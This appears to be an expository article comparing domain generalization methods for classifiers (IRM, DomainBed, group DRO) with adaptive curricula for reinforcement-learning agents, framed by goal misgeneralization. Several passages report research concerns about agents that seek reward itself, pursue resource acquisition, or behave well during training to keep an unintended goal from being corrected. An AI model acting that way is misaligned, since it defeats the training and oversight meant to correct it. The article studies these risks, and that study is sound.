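# Domain Generalization in Classifiers and Adaptive Curricula for Reinforcement-Learning Agents: Where the Comparison Holds and Where It Fails

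## Training on many environments, for classifiers and for agents

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine-learning system on data from several sources so that it also works on data from new sources. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to 2011 work by Blanchard and colleagues on a medical task, automatically classifying cells measured by flow cytometry. Most research since then has dealt with images. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has a similar problem. The agent trains on some versions of a task and must then perform well on versions it has not trained on.

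People in both fields vary the training environments, reasoning that training should then eliminate whatever works in only some of them. This reasoning best fits classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to an input. People now also use it to predict which goals a trained agent will end up with, but it is not obvious that it applies to agents.

### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

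*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) opens with the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The classifier can therefore keep its training error low by labeling pictures with green ground as cows and pictures with beige ground as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

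Suppose the pictures come from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand in green pasture; in the other, 90% do. Each country is an *environment* (also called a "domain"), a source of data with its own mix of inputs and labels. The colour of the ground is an *environment-specific cue*, a feature that predicts the label in some environments but not in others. It predicts the label in both of these countries, though not equally well, and would stop working in a third country where the cows live on beaches. The shape of the animal predicts the label in all three.

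The ordinary way to use such data is *pooled training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM): put all the pictures together and minimise the average error. If $R^e(f)$ is the average error of classifier $f$ in environment $e$, and the $N$ training environments count equally, pooled training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e} R^e(f).$$

Arjovsky and colleagues object that pooling discards useful information. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its makers shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers, but the shuffling erased the record of which features stay the same across writers.

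More precisely, in *domain generalization* the learner has labelled data from a few training environments and must do well in others from which it has none. Researchers disagree about what "do well" means. Arjovsky and colleagues aim to minimise the error in the worst environment of a large set, most of which the learner never sees, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the problem in the same way. Zhu and colleagues instead minimise the expected error in a new environment drawn at random. If a classifier fails completely in a rare environment, its worst-case error is very high, but its average error barely changes.

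### A mouse in a maze

For agents the running picture comes from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A mouse searches a maze for cheese. One particular layout of walls, mouse and cheese is a *level*, and it plays the part that a country plays for the cow pictures. (Reinforcement learning has its own, different use of the word "environment", and for that reason Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, prefer "domain" for a data source.) The mouse's *policy* $\pi$ is its rule for acting: for each situation, a probability for each possible move. Its *return* in level $\theta$ is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting for less:

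$$V(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Reward comes only from cheese, so a good mouse takes the short way to it.

In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" call for the same moves. Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*, meaning a goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels but different behaviour elsewhere. A *distinguishing level* is one in which pursuing the proxy lowers return under the intended goal. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually creates a distinguishing level, but not if the cheese is on the only shortest path to the corner. A mouse heading for the corner then collects the cheese anyway, and the level provides no signal against the proxy.

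Under *domain randomization*, the designer fixes a distribution over levels before training and samples from it throughout, regardless of what the mouse has learned. Maximising average return over those levels is the agent's version of pooled training. An *adaptive curriculum* changes the distribution as the agent's performance changes. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls the automatic choice of levels *unsupervised environment design* (UED). The developer supplies a task with free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles. Starting from a random policy, the procedure generates levels suited to the current policy, trains the policy on them, and repeats. The paper's algorithm, PAIRED, and the later ACCEL both look for levels with high *regret*, which is the best return achievable in a level minus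 the return the agent gets there. If the mouse always runs to the corner, a search for high-regret levels would tend to put the cheese somewhere else.

After training, the agent is tested on unseen levels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers only tests in which the agent gets no further training in the test levels and no data from them. Domain generalization restricts classifiers in much the same way.

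A mouse can fail such a test in two ways. It may take wrong turns and get stuck, which is a failure of capability. Or it may run through an unfamiliar maze without a wrong turn and arrive at an empty corner. This second failure is *goal misgeneralization*, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations after training with a correct reward. If the designer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, the fault would lie in the reward, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls that separate case goal misspecification.

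The formal definitions of goal misgeneralization differ slightly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) applies the term when a policy earns low reward in the new setting and its behaviour fits the pursuit of some reward function better than it fits an undirected routine. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, meaning that a little tuning would bring them out. A mouse that had to be retrained from scratch to find displaced cheese would not count. Both definitions concern behaviour and do not require the network to contain anything identifiable as a goal.

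### The invariance argument

The case for training on many environments goes like this:

1. Training varies the environments, so that an environment-specific cue, or a proxy goal, fails in some of them.
2. Where it fails, relying on it has a price (error for a classifier, lost return for an agent), and training changes the system so as to lower that price.
3. So what survives training is what works in all the training environments.

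People usually also want whatever worked in all the training environments to work in the next one. This requires the old and new environments to be related in some way. Sonar and colleagues concede that without assumptions about this relationship, it may be impossible to find a policy that performs well everywhere.

Premise 2 also depends on how often ground colour misleads the classifier. If the two countries supply equal numbers of cow pictures, green ground is missing from 15% of them, so a classifier that relies on the ground does badly on that 15% and well on the other 85%. Minimising average error doesn't rule out such a classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore also require a representation of the picture, meaning a set of features computed from it, such that the same classifier built on those features is the best possible in every training environment. Ground colour fails this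 test because the probability that a picture with green ground shows a cow differs between the two countries.

Sonar and colleagues apply the same requirement to agents. In their example, a robot must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys are red and green in training and grey in the test. They look for a representation of the robot's observations on which a single rule for acting is optimal in every training domain. Since the colour of a key has no effect on the reward, such a representation should leave it out. The numbered argument is bolder than either proposal because it relies on variety alone, under ordinary training, to achieve the same result.

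One reason to apply this approach to goals is that the problems look alike. Langosco and colleagues compare a proxy goal to the unreliable features that classifiers pick up, since both predict the target well in training but not later. The other reason is that developers have little other evidence about an agent's goal. They know the reward function and the training levels but cannot simply look up what goal the finished agent pursues, and an agent that nobody has built yet has no network to examine.

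Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, face this difficulty because they want to predict the goals of systems far more advanced than those they could study. They use the heuristic that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. A wider range of tasks should then break many accidental correlations, but they do not expect it to break all of them. Many tasks require resources, so a goal of acquiring resources might be rewarded nearly everywhere in training. Premise 1 is false for such a goal, however many tasks the developer adds.

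A more recent version appears in the post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which argues that a motivation gains influence over an AI system to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to reinforce that motivation. Suppose a system has a separate motivation for each familiar kind of task. If it reaches a new training environment where none of them applies, but it can tell which actions would score well, training will shift influence towards motivations that track reward more robustly. If developers only ever use a handful of reward functions, the separate motivations may be enough, in which case training won't replace them.

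The post expects variety to favor some motivations, but not especially the ones developers intend. One of the favored motivations is seeking reward itself. *Physics of RL*, a post built around a deliberately simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, meaning a habit of reasoning about how to get reward and then acting on it. The invariance argument allows for this unwelcome result, because variety could stop the mouse from seeking the corner but leave it seeking something other than cheese, as long as that thing led to reward in every level.

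### Three differences between the cow pictures and the mouse

The two countries were set before training began, and the classifier's errors don't change how many pictures come from each. An adaptive curriculum instead chooses levels based on the agent's failures. This matters for premise 1 because searching for failures may turn up a rare distinguishing level that random sampling would seldom produce.

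Strictly, though, this is a difference between fixed and adaptive training, and it does not run along the border between classifiers and agents. Domain randomization trains agents on a fixed distribution. And classifier training can be adaptive: Arjovsky and colleagues discuss "robust learning", which minimises

$$\max_{e}\,\big(R^e(f)-r_e\big)$$

over the training environments, where $r_e$ is a baseline that allows for some environments being noisier than others. Pressure falls on whichever environment the classifier currently handles worst relative to its baseline, and moves on once another becomes the worst. Anyone who compares a classifier under pooled training with an agent under an adaptive curriculum has changed two things at once and cannot say which of them made the difference.

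Adaptive methods for agents can often train on a wider range of situations than robust learning can. Robust learning can only give more weight to images already collected, whereas a maze generator can build levels that nobody thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can train the agent in distinguishing levels once the search has found them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. The designer need not know the proxy goal beforehand.

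Classifiers and agents also differ in who produces the data inside an environment. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that each environment's examples are drawn independently from that environment's own distribution, which the classifier does not affect. A picture of a cow on a beach stays in the collection however the classifier labels it, and it comes with the correct label, so the classifier can be corrected whenever it gets the picture wrong. The mouse's return, however, depends on the states it visits, and those depend on its own moves. If it runs to an empty corner, it gets no reward, and the zero does not show where the cheese was. Unless it sometimes reaches the cheese by chance, it learns little from a level that should correct its mistake. Premise 2 therefore needs an extra condition for agents, which is that the agent has to behave in ways that reveal both how much reward its mistake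 loses and what it could do instead.

An agent's behaviour can also change what it observes, even when no designer changes the level. Shah and colleagues describe a simulated world in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. A skilled agent may therefore have hardly any trees around it, while a clumsy one still has plenty.

The remaining difference is whether the system learns a prediction rule or a goal. Classifiers and agents both face ambiguous training data. In Shah and colleagues' setup, two versions of any learned function can score equally well in training and behave differently on the test. But an agent with a goal uses its abilities to pursue that goal. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that predicts how much reward those results will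 earn. If the reward model is biased, improving the other model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more skilfully towards the wrong end. Better perception does no comparable harm in a classifier that relies on the colour of the ground.

An agent's goals also raise a possibility that has no clear counterpart in a classifier of cow pictures. Ngo and colleagues worry about an agent that understands it is in training and behaves as its designers want so that training won't change its actual goal. Such an agent could earn full return in every level, including the distinguishing levels, so under premise 2 training would have nothing to correct.

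## What fixed and reweighted mixtures taught about classifiers

Classifiers are the easy case for the invariance argument, yet they often still rely on an environment-specific cue after training on varied environments. The exact reasons matter because each depends on conditions that an agent may or may not meet.

### A cue that pays on average

Arjovsky and colleagues built a test case from the MNIST digits in which a classifier must tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green so that the colour usually agreed with the label, and varied how often it did.

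| | Shape is right | Colour is right |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Training environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Both training environments pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

On the pooled data, predicting from colour gives 15% error and predicting from shape gives 25%, so minimising average error favours a classifier that uses colour. Using both features doesn't help, because colour is more likely to be right when the two disagree, so the best classifier gives the same answers as colour alone.

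Consistent with this, a network trained on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test. No rule based on shape and colour can beat 85% on the pooled data, so the network had probably memorised some individual images too. A network trained only on grey versions of the images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

Colour's reliability varies between the two training environments, but it predicts the label at least as well as shape in both. Dropping colour would therefore raise the training error, and premise 2 of the invariance argument gives the classifier no reason to drop it. In general, pooled training keeps an environment-specific cue whenever it lowers average error over the training mixture.

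The lesson depends on what is in the mixture. Suppose a share $q$ of the training images came from an environment like the test one. Colour would then predict the label correctly on $0.85-0.75q$ of the training data. Once $q$ exceeds 2/15, or about 13%, this falls below the 75% that shape achieves, and the classifier with the lowest average error follows shape.

It also depends on shape being an imperfect guide. If shape always gave the right label, colour could not reduce the error further. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that pooled training can find the invariant classifier in such cases, though it may need data from many environments. They also warn that a network with more parameters than training examples tends towards simple solutions, and a large patch of green is simpler to detect than a cow.

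### What invariant risk minimization does differently

Arjovsky and colleagues' own method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), keeps the environments separate during training. It trains a representation $\Phi$ together with a classifier $w$ that works on its features, by solving

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

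The sum is the ordinary training error, and the constraint is the requirement from the cow example written as a formula.

Solving this exactly would mean finding the best $w$ for every environment each time $\Phi$ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the whole prediction, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The penalty measures whether the error in environment $e$ would fall if the predictions became slightly more or less confident. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

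A network that classifies by colour and is trained on the pooled digits will be about 85% confident in its answers. That confidence is too low for the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and too high for the one where it is right 80% of the time. Rescaling would help in both, so the network incurs a penalty. A network that classifies by shape with 75% confidence needs no rescaling in either environment.

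IRM scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% at test, where a classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75%. It lost nearly 17 points of training accuracy and gained almost 50 points at test. This is worthwhile only if colour's reliability may change, because if it stays between 80% and 90%, IRM discards useful information.

The two methods were also tuned differently. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, but chose the settings for pooled training arbitrarily. A developer facing an unknown environment has no test data from it to guide that choice.

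### How many environments it takes

For IRM to work, the training environments have to expose every cue that varies. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments that requires. In their model, each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two sets of features:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

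The invariant features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ have a mean and variance that depend on the environment. The learner receives only a scrambled combination of the two, $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, but it has unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments.

If $f$ is linear, there is a sharp threshold:

- When $E>d_e$, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint and supports a non-zero classifier ignores the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases.
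- When $E\le d_e$ and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint while using environmental features. Its error is strictly lower than that of the best classifier built on invariant features alone.

With too few environments, then, IRM relies on environmental features even if the optimisation is perfect.

This happens because the learner can combine the environmental features into a single number $p\cdot z_e$, where $p$ is a vector of length 1. It needs a $p$ for which $p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,c$ in every training environment, with the same constant $c$. That gives one equation per environment and one unknown per environmental feature, so a solution exists as long as the environments do not outnumber the features. The best coefficient on the combined feature is then $2c$ in every environment, so the combination passes the test for stability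 even though it is made of unstable cues.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with too few environments, a classifier can satisfy the invariance constraint using only environmental features. It can even make fewer errors than the invariant classifier in every training environment where those features are informative enough.

The coloured digits have one environmental feature and two environments, which is enough environments for the theorem, although the digits do not fit the Gaussian model. Photographs vary in many more ways, including lighting, camera, season and background. If 50 such features varied independently, the theorem would require at least 51 environments.

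When $f$ is non-linear, counting the training environments is no longer enough to tell whether IRM will find the invariant classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the environmental features on inputs typical of the training environments and uses them everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, so on training data it is almost indistinguishable from the invariant classifier. In a test environment far enough from all the training ones, its predictions are nearly the same as those of a classifier trained on the pooled data. If the environmental cues are reversed strongly enough there, it is almost always wrong.

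This shows that such a classifier exists and scores well, but not that training would produce it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

Their own counterexample needs only one environmental cue and reduces each coloured digit to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape is right 90% of the time. Colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. Pooled training, the exact form of IRM, and IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty all predict the label that shape indicates, but they differ in how much colour shifts their confidence. Their squared-error losses at test are 0.28 for pooled training, 0.18 for exact IRM and 0.38 for IRMv1. So IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, depends on colour more than pooled training does.

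The cause is IRMv1's simplified penalty, which tests only whether rescaling all the predictions would help. Some predictions pass that test while still depending on colour. IRMv1 keeps the same bad solution no matter how many environments are added in which colour is right more than 72% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digit images with these proportions, the damage was milder, and IRMv1 did about as badly as pooled training.

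Adding training environments also helps only if the unseen environments are suitably related to them. Kamath and colleagues consider environments controlled by a numerical parameter. If the data distribution is only known to change continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many training environments can fail to reveal which relationships hold elsewhere, because the pattern may change direction outside the range they cover. If the dependence is analytic, so smooth that its behaviour on a small interval determines it everywhere, then almost any two environments are enough for exact IRM, at least when there are finitely many possible inputs and labels.

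### DomainBed and the strength of pooled training

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of specialised methods, but had tested them on different datasets with different networks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for comparing them under equal conditions. Its first version compared nine algorithms, including pooled training, on seven image datasets. Each dataset contained several environments, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object.

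For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all environments but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random draws of settings for each algorithm. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Choosing among the 20 draws is difficult when the test environment is unknown. DomainBed compares three rules for making this choice. Training-domain validation holds back some data from every training environment and picks the settings that do best on it. Leave-one-domain-out holds back each training environment in turn. The third rule uses data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include this rule for comparison but do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

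| Rule for choosing settings | Coloured digits: pooled | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven datasets: pooled | All seven datasets: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Under training-domain validation, pooled training averaged 67.0%. CORAL, which aligns the mean and covariance of the features across environments, was the best of the other methods at 67.2%, and IRM averaged 66.0%. No method beat pooled training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules.

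On the coloured digits, IRM beat pooled training by almost 12 points when settings were chosen using data from the test environment, but gained nothing when they were chosen using data from the training environments. This is probably because colour predicts the label in the training environments, so settings that let the network use colour score well on validation data drawn from them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

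Pooled training scores 52.0% in DomainBed, compared with 17.1% in the original experiment, probably because DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn and averages the results. In two of the three cases, the training data include the environment with reversed colours, so colour predicts the label correctly at most half the time across the pooled data. A network that relied on shape in those two cases and on colour in the third would average about 53%. Pooled training therefore probably does lead a network to discard colour once the mixture contains enough counterexamples.

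DomainBed is weaker evidence on removing misleading cues than its size suggests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in six of its seven datasets, changing the environment alters what the images look like but probably not which label a given image should get. The relation between image and label changes only in the coloured digits. A method could therefore be good at removing misleading cues and still gain little on the benchmark's average.

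Later work made pooled training harder to beat. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved parts of the training procedure that DomainBed had left alone. It starts from a better pretrained network, uses performance on held-out data to choose how long to train, and then retrains on all the data, including the held-out part. It also averages the network's parameters over the course of training. On five DomainBed datasets, these changes raised the accuracy of a standard image network, ResNet-50, from 64.2% to 68.9%. The best earlier combination of specialised methods had reached 68.1%. With a larger network, ViT-B, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 78.6%.

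Part of that gain comes from better pretraining, which the older methods in the comparison did not have. When Teterwak and colleagues added MIRO, a specialised method, to their improved procedure, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.4%. Specialised methods had added up to about four points to the older version of pooled training. The smaller gain suggests that much of their earlier advantage came from fixing weaknesses that ordinary tuning also fixes.

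IRM was still disputed in 2026. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested it on book reviews, news articles and film plots. The researchers planted a misleading cue in each kind of text in three ways: the label produced the cue, a hidden common cause produced both, or biased selection made the two occur together. They varied how closely the cue matched the label across the training environments, and they reversed that relationship at test.

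IRM beat pooled training in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On held-out data resembling the training data, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points. When the cue worked equally well in both training environments, IRM had no difference to use and was equivalent to pooled training. Even a small difference was often enough for IRM to help.

Results were less consistent when the cues were less artificial. In a collection of real biographies, Grunenwald and colleagues varied how closely gender was associated with profession and reversed the association at test. IRM raised average accuracy from about 43% to 79%. They also inserted the names of well-known actors into film reviews as cues to whether the review was positive. There, a moderate penalty raised accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%, and a strong one lowered it to 70.4%, although the strong penalty did make the classifier depend less on the names.

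They trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so their results do not rule out the failures that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe for more flexible networks. The results do help explain those of DomainBed. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and more when researchers built them to differ in a known bias. Specialised methods rarely beat tuned pooled training on naturally occurring environments, but they can beat it by a lot when the environments expose the bias.

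### Putting weight on the worst environment

Another approach changes how much each part of the data counts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into groups.
2. Measure the classifier's average loss in each group.
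3. Give more weight to the groups with higher loss, and adjust the classifier to lower the weighted loss.
4. Measure again and repeat.

If $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat P_g$ is the training data in group $g$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

Minimizing the loss on the worst *mixture* of groups is equivalent to minimizing the loss on the worst single group. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

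If the two training environments of the coloured digits are the groups, the method still selects colour, because colour is right 80% of the time in its worst environment and shape only 75%. Setting a separate baseline for each environment, as in the robust learning of the previous section, makes no difference, because colour has the lower error in both. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a solution to the robust problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors, where small changes make no first-order improvement. For the digits, colour has the lower error in every such average.

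If the groups are instead combinations of label and colour, a classifier that follows colour is wrong on every image in the groups where the two disagree, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. One that follows shape still gets 75%, so Group DRO would now select shape, even though the images are the same.

Sagawa and colleagues form their groups in this second way. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images with water or land backgrounds. Each group is one combination of bird type and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Forming these groups requires the designer to know about the background cue beforehand and label it in the training data. If nobody has identified the cue, reweighting helps only if the cue happens to fail in some available group.

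### When the weights stop mattering

Group DRO can fail even with the right groups. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with pooled training on Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity faces), and MultiNLI (sentence pairs). The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

| | Waterbirds: pooled | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: pooled | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: pooled | MultiNLI: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
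| Standard training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. The networks were large enough to classify nearly every training example correctly, even in the rarest groups, so the loss was close to zero in every group and reweighting could change little. Test results were poor because the networks had in effect memorised the few examples from the rare groups and failed to generalise from them.

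The results change when something prevents the network from fitting all the training data, such as a strong penalty on large parameters (an L2 penalty) or early stopping. The network must then make some errors, and pooled training makes them in the rare groups, where they add little to the average loss. Group DRO does not. Neither group DRO nor a limit on fitting is enough alone. A strong penalty without group DRO cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. The penalty also did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping produced a clear gain.

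In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already found a similar effect with fixed weights. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and multiplied the loss for one class by a constant, called an *importance weight*. They tried ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network called dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relationship to the weights. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed about individual test images roughly as often as networks with the same importance weights but different random starting points.

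The theory behind this is clearest for a linear classifier when a straight boundary can separate the training classes. Once the classifier separates them, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the classifier's parameters. As the parameters grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss, and the boundary approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The position of that widest-gap boundary depends on where the training points lie, not on how heavily the loss weights each one.

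Xu, Ye and Ruan later formally explained the effect for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). A small 2025 study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated some of the experiments and found the same fading. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty or batch normalisation (a way of rescaling signals inside a network) restored part of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. How much a weight matters therefore depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty.

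Reweighting has limited effect when a network can fit all its training data and is trained until it does. New examples, however, can change where the decision boundary has to go.

### An adversary that keeps choosing

In the worst-case analysis so far, the designer chooses a classifier once and then faces the worst mixture. An adaptive curriculum involves many rounds of choice and response. The closest theoretical counterpart for classifiers is *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021), which treats domain generalization as a repeated game.

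In round $t$, a player chooses a classifier with parameters $\hat\beta_t$. An adversary who knows the choice then picks a mixture of a fixed set of environments, and the player suffers the classifier's average loss $f_t(\hat\beta_t)$ on it. The player sees the mixture and may choose a different classifier in the next round. After $T$ rounds, the player's regret is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\hat\beta_t)-\min_{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta).$$

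Unlike an agent's regret in a level, this compares the player with the single classifier that would have done best over the whole sequence.

If the adversary can only mix the environments in the ordinary way, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one, pooled training is as good as any strategy can be. The player simply minimises the total loss over everything seen so far. Its regret then grows like $\log T$, so the average regret per round tends to zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a slower rate of growth in the worst case, even one that knows all the environments in advance. (The exception is when one classifier is optimal in every environment, since the adversary then has nothing to exploit.)

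This does not show that pooled training removes environment-specific cues. If the adversary mixes the two training environments of the coloured digits, colour predicts the label correctly between 80% and 90% of the time in every mixture, so the best single classifier in hindsight follows colour. Pooled training can also have low regret by following colour, and would still fail in the reversed environment.

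Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also study a stronger adversary, using a proposal by Krueger and colleagues. The weights still sum to one, but each may now be as low as $-\alpha$. This is a way to extrapolate beyond the training environments. With the coloured digits, the adversary can put weight $1+\alpha$ on the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and $-\alpha$ on the one where it is right 90% of the time. Colour's accuracy is then

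$$0.8(1+\alpha)-0.9\alpha=0.8-0.1\alpha.$$

Shape's accuracy stays at 75%. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, a designer preparing for the worst case should prefer shape, even though it isn't the better predictor in any training environment. $\alpha$ would have to be 7 to reach the actual test environment, where colour is right 10% of the time.

This form of extrapolation is much harder for the player. If the adversary can respond to each of the player's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret tends to zero. If the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, a solution exists, but computing it is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. Even with unlimited computing power, regret grows at least like $\sqrt T$. A version of pooled training that adds random noise to the total loss before minimising it achieves that rate.

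These theorems assume strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single lowest point, but the losses of deep networks lack these properties. The game also restricts the adversary to recombining environments that exist before the game starts, and even the extrapolated environments only reweight the same errors. An adversary with a maze generator could build the reversed environment directly.

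## How PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL choose environments

Dennis and colleagues call a task with free parameters, such as a maze generator, an *underspecified environment*. Choosing a setting $\theta$ from the set of possible settings $\Theta$ gives a complete level, such as a maze with a position for the mouse, the cheese and each wall. The parameters can also change from step to step, as when a simulator pushes on a robot's joints while the robot moves.

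In symbols, the regret of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

If no policy could do better in a level, regret there is zero, however low the return.

A designer who doesn't know which levels the agent will face has to decide which ones matter most. Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance, and Dennis and colleagues match three classical rules for making such decisions to three ways of picking levels.

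| Decision rule | Policy it prefers | Levels to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason (Laplace) | Highest average return, with all settings equally likely | Drawn uniformly at random |
| Maximin (Wald) | Highest worst-case return | Those where the current policy's return is lowest |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Smallest worst-case regret | Those where the current policy's regret is highest |

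The first row is domain randomization with a uniform distribution. The third is the rule that PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL all try to approximate:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi;\theta).$$

### Lowest return against highest regret

Suppose a mouse always runs to the top-left corner, and an adversary can choose among three levels. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
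|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cheese across the maze, with a clear path | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cheese sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes return picks the level with the sealed cheese. The mouse gets nothing there whatever it does, so it can't learn anything from it. An adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by picking that level, because a perfect mouse would get nothing either. It picks the second level, where the mouse is doing badly and could do better.

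Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulated hopping robot. The adversary could apply forces to the robot's joints, and the researchers gradually raised its strength to match the robot's. At full strength, an adversary that minimised return drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while one that maximised regret kept the task solvable.

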